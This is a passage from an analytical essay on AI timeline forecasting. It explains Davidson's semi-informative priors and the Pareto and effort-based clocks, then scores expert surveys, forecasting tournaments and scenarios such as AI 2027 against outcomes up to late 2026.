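| By 2036 | 12.5% | 9% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 26% | 21% | 3% |
| After 2196 | 29% | 19% | Less than 0.01% |
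| After 2396 | 16% | 3% | Practically zero |

The Pareto distribution gives more probability to very early and very late arrival than a constant hazard rate or a bell curve does. Its hazard rate, the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, is highest now and falls over time, while the constant rate that gives the same median is only 1% a year. Under the bell curve, the hazard rate starts near zero and rises as 2096 approaches. Fallenstein and Mennen therefore concluded that a Pareto calls for "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed distribution with the same median.

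### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The Pareto model's weakness is that it uses only the time already spent as evidence. It assigns the same probability to success in the next year after one year of failure as to success in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. But people knew before they started that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson set out to include that knowledge while leaving out everything about how AI works.

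Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year how much AI research had been done, how much computing power it had used and whether AGI had arrived. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

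Davidson began with Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first real trial. After 64 failed years, there is one success in 66 trials, counting the imaginary ones, so the chance for the next year is 1/66. Repeating the calculation year by year from 2020 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

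But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Changing the unit also changes the early answers. With trials of two years the ten-year chance is 83%, and with trials of one month it is 99%. Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. It expresses how hard the problem looked before anyone tried.
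- The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds that view. A higher number means that failures change it less.
- The start date is the point from which failures count.
- The trial definition is the clock, which can count years, research or computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

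1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials have failed. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought that a century of failure should matter about as much as it does with one virtual success, and he preferred values between 0.5 and 1. As the number of virtual successes grows without limit, the failures stop affecting the forecast, which approaches a constant hazard rate.

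#### The first-trial probability

This input affects the answer most, and the evidence for it is poor. One of the four groups of comparable cases Davidson looked at was a list of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and eventually built. The median time to completion was 75 years, but the list leaves out the fields that failed. Allowing for that, Davidson conservatively estimated 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century.

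The other groups gave different figures. Only about two past technologies have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggested a first-trial probability below 1/130. About one in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is resolved each year, though proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson also considered applying the method to every transformative technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If there were ten such projects, a first-trial probability above 1/100 would predict implausibly many successes in the following decade.

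Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak, favoured a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and settled on 1/300. With one virtual success and trials counted in calendar years from 1956, this gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) is a useful explanation, but it mistakenly reports 4% as the first-trial probability.

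The next table extends the calculation to the end of 2026. It uses Davidson's formula with one virtual success and a start date of 1956. Late arrival here includes the possibility that human-level AI never arrives.

| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Arrival after 2050 | Arrival after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 75% | 49% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 83% | 62% |
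| 1/100 | 1/170 | 88% | 70% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 94% | 83% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 98% | 94% |

A person who started in 1956 with a yearly chance of 1/300 ends up giving a 94% chance to arrival after 2050. Most of that pessimism comes from the starting estimate, which already implied that it would take about three centuries to reach an even chance of success. The 70 years of failure only reduced the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson likewise concluded that failure so far is a good reason not to be confident of very early arrival, but that it can't by itself justify a probability near zero.

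#### The start date

Choosing an earlier start date adds failures, which lowers the probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if failures count from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, and about 9% if they count from 1956. The chance is 3% if they count from 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent thought in symbols, and 0.2% if they count from 5000 BC.

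In the last figure, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the 1990s as an attempt at AGI. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to between 4% and 5%. With these more realistic weights, the start date matters much less.

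The *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule is more sensitive to the starting year because it has no first-trial probability to limit the effect. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 lowers the chance of arrival after 2050 from 74% to 52%.

### How the choice of clock decides the tail

Calendar time is a poor measure of the effort put into AI. A few dozen people worked on it in the late 1950s, while many thousands do now, with far more computing power. If the chance of success depends on effort, the 70 years of failure are much weaker evidence about the next 24 years than they would be if effort had been constant.

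Suppose the total effort since 1956 grows by 7% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Let *n* now stand for the total effort so far instead of the number of years. After *t* more years the total will be *n* × e^(0.07*t*), and the chance that AI has still not arrived becomes

*n* / (*n* × e^(0.07*t*)) = e^(−0.07*t*).

The *n* cancels out, so the distribution no longer has a fat tail. The hazard rate is now a constant 7% a year, because each year's new effort is the same share of everything tried before. For arrival after 2050, *t* is 24 and the probability is about 19%, compared with 74% using the calendar clock. Both figures come from the same record and assume the same ignorance about how hard the problem is.

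The result depends on growth that can't last forever. If annual effort stayed at its present level, total effort would grow by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, and the chance of arrival more than *t* years from now would be 1 / (1 + 0.07*t*). This is the *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule again, with an *n* of about 14 years. The chance of arrival after 2050 would be 37%, and the distribution would again have a fat tail. If work on AI stopped altogether, the chance that it had arrived would stop rising.

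Davidson rejected this simple count of researcher-years. If researcher-years grow exponentially, a forecaster using it is as confident of success next year after a thousand years of failure as after fifty. It also concentrates most of the probability in a few decades, which seemed too precise for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000.

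The justification comes from an economic model of research in which the level of technology, *A*, rises at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*,

where *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant and *φ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate, which implies that *φ* is below 1. The equation then makes *A* proportional to a fixed power of total researcher-years. If *φ* is 0.5, for example, each 1% increase in researcher-years raises the level of technology by about 2%. Davidson assumed that each percentage gain in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each percentage gain in researcher-years does too.

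On this clock, steady exponential growth produces the same number of trials every year. If total effort had grown by 7% a year since 1956 and kept growing at that rate, the *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule would again put the chance of arrival after 2050 at 74%, the same as on the calendar clock. Faster growth from now on would lower that chance and slower growth would raise it, because the growth rate determines how many further 1% increases occur before 2050.

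The following figures apply the same rule to each clock. They assume 7% growth in total effort up to the end of 2026.

| Clock | Annual effort after 2026 | Arrival after 2050 | Arrival after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Makes no difference | 74% | 49% |
| Total effort | Keeps growing | 19% | 0.6% |
| Total effort | Grows until 2036, then stays level | 25% | 9% |
| Total effort | Stays level | 37% | 16% |
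| 1% increases in total effort | Keeps growing | 74% | 49% |
| 1% increases in total effort | Stays level | 83% | 73% |

The chance of arrival after 2100 ranges from under 1% to 73%, even though every row uses the same starting point and the same failures. Anyone who cites decades of failure as evidence for late arrival therefore has to say how to count them. The main question is whether a year of research today is worth as much as a year in 1960, or whether each further step takes more research than the last. Davidson's choice has better support from the history of technology, but that history mostly concerns whole economies, and a single field could behave differently.

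Levelling off in the number of researchers has an extreme effect on Davidson's clock over very long periods. In one calculation, the number grows at 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant. Viewed from 1956, this gives a 51% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years and a 41% chance that it takes more than a million. With growth of 12.9%, the figures are 32% and 28%. Probabilities about the next million years are hard to take seriously, but these show how easily a model of this kind produces an enormous tail.

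#### Clocks for researchers and computing power

Davidson based the first-trial probability for the researcher clock on how quickly a typical field grows. American research as a whole had grown at about 4.3% a year, so a field growing at that rate should get the same forecast as on the calendar clock. AI was growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so it went through its trials about two and a half times as fast. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

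The clock for computing power counts each 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop any AI system. To set its first-trial probability, Davidson compared the value of computing power with that of research. Better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research had roughly doubled in the same period, so one doubling of research seemed worth about five doublings of computing power.

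Two other versions were based on biology. One assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers used as much computing as a human brain does in 30 years, and the other assumed the same chance by the time they used as much as all animal nervous systems did during evolution. Averaging all the versions gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. Versions with half the weight in this average assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach only $100 million by 2036, but developers passed that figure by 2023.

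A faster clock adds future trials, which makes AI more likely, but it also adds past failures, which lower the estimated chance per trial. A late start date removes many of those failures, so the highest estimates combine a fast clock, a high first-trial probability and a start around 2000. These estimates of the chance by 2036 were 25% on the researcher clock and 28% on the computing clock.

For his final estimate, Davidson gave 30% initial weight to each of the three clocks and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted the absence of AGI, as in the comparison between the fast and slow hypotheses. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More extreme inputs gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100. Epoch AI puts the chance by 2050 at about 11%, which leaves about 89% for AGI arriving later or never.

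The weight on "never" grows with every failure, but usually not by much. If it starts at 20% and the alternative is a first-trial probability of 1/300 on the calendar clock, it reaches only 23% by 2020. If the alternative is 1/10, it reaches 67%, because six decades of failure after 1956 would be unlikely with such a high starting probability.

#### What the model leaves out

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch's explanation, objected in the comments that it is unreasonable to assume a constant chance of success per trial over the whole history of attempts to make something. The objection is clearly right about the early years, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when so many necessary steps were missing.

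Davidson tested how much this mattered by dividing AGI into several independent tasks, all of which researchers must complete. The chance of success then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. With the chance of success in the first hundred years held at 25%, using two tasks raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and using a hundred raised it to 6.9%. This more realistic shape moves probability from years that have already passed to later ones.

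These versions assume only that at least one task remains. If a forecaster knows that several independent tasks remain, and that researchers have failed at each of them since 1956, late arrival becomes much more likely. Even with Laplace's very optimistic first-trial probability of one half, requiring three such tasks reduces the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%, and by 2120 from 61% to 22%. This is one of the better ways to argue from past failure to a substantial probability of very late arrival, but someone must name the tasks and show that they are independent, even though success at one problem in AI has often helped with others.

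The framework also handles an upper limit poorly. Suppose someone knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 computing operations and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. With one virtual success, the model gives a better-than-even chance that AGI arrives by 10^23 operations, very near the bottom of the range. The distribution's tail is so fat that leaving only 10% of the probability beyond the limit requires concentrating the rest near the start. Davidson recommended a different distribution for anyone who believes in such a limit.

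Davidson deliberately had the person in isolation know nothing about what AI systems can do, which is the model's largest omission. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 reduced the estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. By 2026 the omission could make the estimates too low, because it also excludes what AI systems have learned to do since 2021. Davidson offered the model as a starting point to combine with evidence about AI capabilities. That evidence is not enough to pin down a date, as Forethought says of current evidence in general.

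### Stretching forecasts by past errors

None of these models uses the failed dates. A simple way to use them is to divide the time something took by the time forecasters expected it to take, then multiply the wait in a current forecast by that ratio. Simon expected a computer chess champion within ten years and it took forty, a ratio of 4. Using that ratio would move a median forecast of 2035, nine years away, to 2062.

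Stretching a forecast spreads its dates apart, unlike moving it later by a fixed number of years. When forecast A from the opening comparison was moved ten years later, it gave a 12% chance of arrival after 2060. Doubling every wait in it instead moves the median by only nine years, to 2044, but gives about a 24% chance of arrival after 2060. If the right ratio is uncertain, the tail also becomes fatter in the strict sense, for the same reason that it does when the hazard rate is unknown.

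The ratio of actual to expected wait is hard to find because the actual wait is unknown until human-level AI arrives. The list that Armstrong coded gives only the expected waits. For Simon's 1960 prediction of machines that could do any human work, the ratio was at least 2 in 2000, is at least 3.3 now, and will keep rising until human-level AI arrives. Averaging the current ratios of failed predictions would therefore understate their errors. It would also overstate the error of forecasters as a group, because it would leave out predictions whose dates haven't passed.

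Including the open predictions requires assuming an arrival date, as the following examples show. If a forecaster gave a range, the table uses the midpoint.

| Prediction | Expected wait | Ratio if AI arrives in 2030 | In 2060 | In 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 20 years | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Minsky, 1967 | 27 years | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Waltz, 1988 | 49 years | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Armstrong, 2007 | 200 years | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
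| Legg, 2009 | 19 years | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Median | | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Someone who expects AI in 2030 would barely lengthen a present forecast, while someone who expects it in 2100 would multiply every wait by almost five. Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, but they can learn from the patients who have died. The AI predictions all concern the same event, which has not happened yet. Collecting more of them would not help much, because their ratios all depend on that one unknown date.

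A forecaster who stretches a present forecast and then mixes in the *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule double counts the fact that AI has not arrived, as described earlier. The old ratios are large only because of that fact, and the rule also relies on it.

Predictions of narrower milestones avoid this circularity because their outcomes are known. Simon's chess forecast has a ratio of 4, Turing's fifty-year forecast about the imitation game has a ratio of 1.3 to 1.5, and Moravec's forecast of brain-like computing power for $1,000 has a ratio of about 0.8 because it came true early. Multiplying the present predicted wait of nine years by these ratios would put the median anywhere from 2033 to 2062. Only a larger set of forecasts with known outcomes could narrow that range.

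## Scoring forecasts made since 2016

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has produced most AI progress since about 2012, and many forecasts from this period now have known outcomes. Forecasters in this period usually gave medians or probabilities on defined questions, so scoring their predictions takes less guesswork than scoring Simon's or Minsky's. If they shared the earlier forecasters' bias, most of their dates should have been too early and most of their predicted test scores too high.

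### The 32 milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. She wrote to people who had recently published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and about a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. Scott Alexander scored their median dates for Asterisk in June 2023 and judged the group "just right", because the dates that were too early balanced those that were too late.

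The researchers were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Eleven of the 32 milestones had a median predicted date of 2023 or earlier. Alexander also counted eleven as reached, but only five were in both groups. The researchers expected AI to beat the best players of StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020, but Alexander counted neither as done. AI learned to transcribe speech, write simple Python programs and explain its moves in a game four or five years earlier than they expected.

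Alexander scored the forecasts too early to include the group's largest error, which was about proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. The researchers predicted this for 2066, the latest date they gave. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so that forecast was forty years too late. The milestones AI has yet to reach are at most about six years overdue, because the earliest date for any of them was 2020.

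AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a rerun with almost identical questions, which about 740 researchers answered. Alexander scored the answers in 2023 and found that nine milestones had come earlier than this group expected and none had come later. This is weaker evidence of pessimism than it appears, because the earliest date the group gave for any milestone was 2024, so any milestone that had already happened had to count as early.

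The probabilities are better evidence. The researchers had given each of eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being met so soon. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away. Some respondents also seem not to have known what AI could already do. A program beat professional poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027.

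### Forecasting tournaments

Tournament players have more reason than survey respondents to think about their answers, because organisers score the answers and sometimes pay the players. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that awards points for accurate forecasts. The questions had time horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023.

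Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the true answer fell within each combined forecast. If forecasters are unbiased, the true answer should fall in the lower half of their distribution half the time, in the bottom tenth one time in ten, and so on. Prieto found no sign of bias across all 69 questions.

But that balance came from opposite errors on different kinds of question. AI systems did better than forecasters expected on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare them, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than expected. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than forecast, though chance could explain that. Prieto doubts that the overestimates reveal much about AI, because the computing questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number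 of papers in a six-month period can depend on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were also not very good. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible answers, but their average score was well below the site's usual standard. Earlier results, up to about 2021, do not show consistent optimism or pessimism either. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive signs that Metaculus forecasters expected too much progress. Prieto found no bias in a separate set of 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts.

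The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a clearer result. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

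| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The same people overestimated progress on clean energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts forecast $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a formula that extended the current trend.

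The four AI results are less damning than four independent failures would be, because faster-than-expected progress in language models affected all four questions.

### Forecasts for 2025

Superforecasters and survey respondents include many people who expect human-level AI late. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited a very different group for its survey of forecasts for 2025, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of the 421 participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. If enthusiasm still made people predict too much progress, this group's forecasts should have been too high. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

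| Benchmark | Best score when the year began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

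Epoch AI considered the medians good except the one for Cybench, which was 20 points too low. Some participants had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on that benchmark, since skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. The OSWorld forecast also looks worse than it did at first, because Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The participants overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified.

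Their forecasts about AI's effects on the world were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Tripling was at the upper end of the growth rates many of them used, and would have raised even the correct figure to only $19.2 billion. But they overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

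Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other participants did, but were about as accurate. So they did not generally overestimate a year's progress.

Some faster forecasts for 2025 failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled having found reasonably compelling arguments that AI systems might, by August, complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. The evaluation organisation METR calls this length of task a system's time horizon. Time horizons had not reached eight hours by then, although they were doubling faster than in 2024, about every 135 days instead of every 185.

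### Todd's scorecard for 2026

The underestimates grew in 2026. Todd scored his own forecasts alongside other people's, including those he made in August 2025 as a member of an expert panel. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. It had solved 94% by September, a level he hadn't expected until around 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

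Most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies, which may prove too high.

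Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a score, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

The long list of forecasts that AI has beaten is limited evidence, because most of the misses may come from one surprise. If progress speeds up, everyone who extended the slower trend will underestimate it on every task at once. If progress had slowed instead, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The early predictions were not independent either, since they came from a few people who knew each other.

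Todd and most others were right, however, to expect AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Anyone who expected the benchmark results to transform the economy straight away would have been too early.

### The Millennium Prize problem

The largest error in the recent record concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

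The researchers expected to wait about 29 years but waited less than two. The actual wait was about 0.06 times the expected wait, compared with 4 times for Simon's chess prediction.

Later forecasters came closer but were still surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly over the 15 years, and it happened within the first year. The forecast correctly favoured this outcome but gave little warning that it would come so soon. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea.

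Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Mathematics may not be typical. A machine can often check a mathematical answer automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics than on work whose quality takes people months to judge. The researchers whose forecast about a famous theorem was nearly thirty years too late could still be about right, or too early, about work that takes months to judge.

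### AI 2027 and other bold forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed forecast of fast progress. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. The scenario gives figures for many intermediate steps, so readers can start scoring it before the scenario ends. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

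The AI Futures Project grades its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace the scenario predicted. If actual progress is 75% as fast, something predicted for 24 months after publication takes 32 months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace through 2025 at about 65%. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would reach a $500 billion valuation in June, and OpenAI did so in October. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion.

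The authors got 65% by averaging over categories, because nearly half of the individual predictions concern computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Time horizons progressed at 66% of the pace shown on the graph that accompanied the scenario, but that graph contained an error, and they progressed at 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to 70 to 90%, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so events were taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario. Todd reports that the largest company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario was wrong about politics and public opinion. As far as the group knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, and the survey the group had chosen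 to track public attention to AI showed no increase.

Then in November, progress overtook the *AI 2027* scenario on the measure closest to its central claim. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the five-month lead is uncertain. Still, people famous for expecting AI early had expected too much progress in 2025 and then, on this measure, too little in 2026.

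Company leaders have been the most consistently optimistic group. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

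A list like this makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, because it omits events that came sooner than anyone had predicted. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has the same problem. It has graded 69 of its own predictions for the year ahead, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 23 don't include the big developments that the reviewers failed to foresee.

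### How the predicted wait changed

Forecasts of human-level AI itself can't be scored this way, but repeated surveys show whether the predicted wait has stayed constant.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the first well-known survey of the period, carried out in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, about 27 to 37 years ahead. The surveys that began in 2016 are easier to compare with each other because their questions hardly changed. In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than human-level AI. Respondents also answer a second question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

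| Survey | Every task: median date | Wait | Every occupation: median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 forecast, from 2,778 researchers, of when AI could do every task, and Sarma and colleagues give the change in the forecast for every occupation. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to do every task by 2061, 45 years later. Keeping that date would have shortened the wait by seven years by 2023, and keeping the 45-year wait would have moved the date to 2068. Instead, the wait fell by 21 years, mostly between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

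The exact dates deserve little weight. To get one, analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A change from 2061 to 2060 could easily come from different respondents or a different method of calculation, but a 13-year change between surveys one year apart, with nearly identical questions, is harder to dismiss.

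The pattern was weaker for the narrower milestones. Alexander found that between 2016 and 2022 the median milestone date moved three years later, half the shift that would have kept the predicted wait the same. He suspects that some researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded suitably hopeful, and that the 2016 group looked accurate partly because progress happened to match that number.

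Over five years, the forecast wait for general AI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5. Much of the change came early, and it was uneven. The easier of the site's two main questions asks for a system that can, among other things, pass the SAT school exam, play video games and pass a Turing test. Its forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and then rose by perhaps 15 years. It dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that by October 2022 the forecast was 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one.

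Other forecasters who repeated the exercise also moved their dates earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report that Yudkowsky criticised, moved her median from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022, so the implied wait fell from about 30 years to 18. The *AI 2027* team's dates became later during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

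These changes break the constant-wait pattern, at least for the groups that made them, because their dates moved earlier as the years passed instead of later, as the old dates had. But in the same month that Metaculus gave 2028 and 2040, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 2060, a wait of 38 years, for a threshold between Metaculus's two.

The shorter predicted wait shows that forecasters responded to events, which AI Impacts had found little sign of in the older predictions. It is not necessarily more accurate, and forecasters may have responded too much. The Metaculus crowd took twenty years off its forecast, put most of them back, and then removed them again. Alexander could find no good reason for putting them back.

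### Test scores and arrival dates

Suppose someone expected AI to pass a benchmark in 2030 and reach human level in 2035, but it passed the benchmark in 2026. If the remaining work takes five years as expected, human-level AI arrives in 2031 and the forecast was four years too late. If the remaining work takes 25 years, it arrives in 2051 and the forecast was 16 years too early. The early benchmark result is consistent with either error.

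Forecasters disagree most about that remaining work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how much closer a high score brings human-level AI, so both could predict next year's scores equally well. The 2025 survey fits this, since people who expected human-level AI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found no relationship between accuracy on its resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI.

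The few predicted arrival dates that have already passed were very early ones. The AI Forecast Ledger lists Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade.

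Some of the arrival dates are also too inconsistent to represent a settled opinion. Grace thought the survey questions about tasks and occupations asked the same thing in different ways, yet the 2016 answers were 77 years apart. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a questionnaire soon afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The definitions differ, but the extra twenty years should have offset some of that difference.

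The Bostrom question also had a version for 2030. The superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and the tournament's AI experts put it at 9%. These will be among the first arrival forecasts from a large tournament to reach their deadline.

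## Judging whether the old failures still apply

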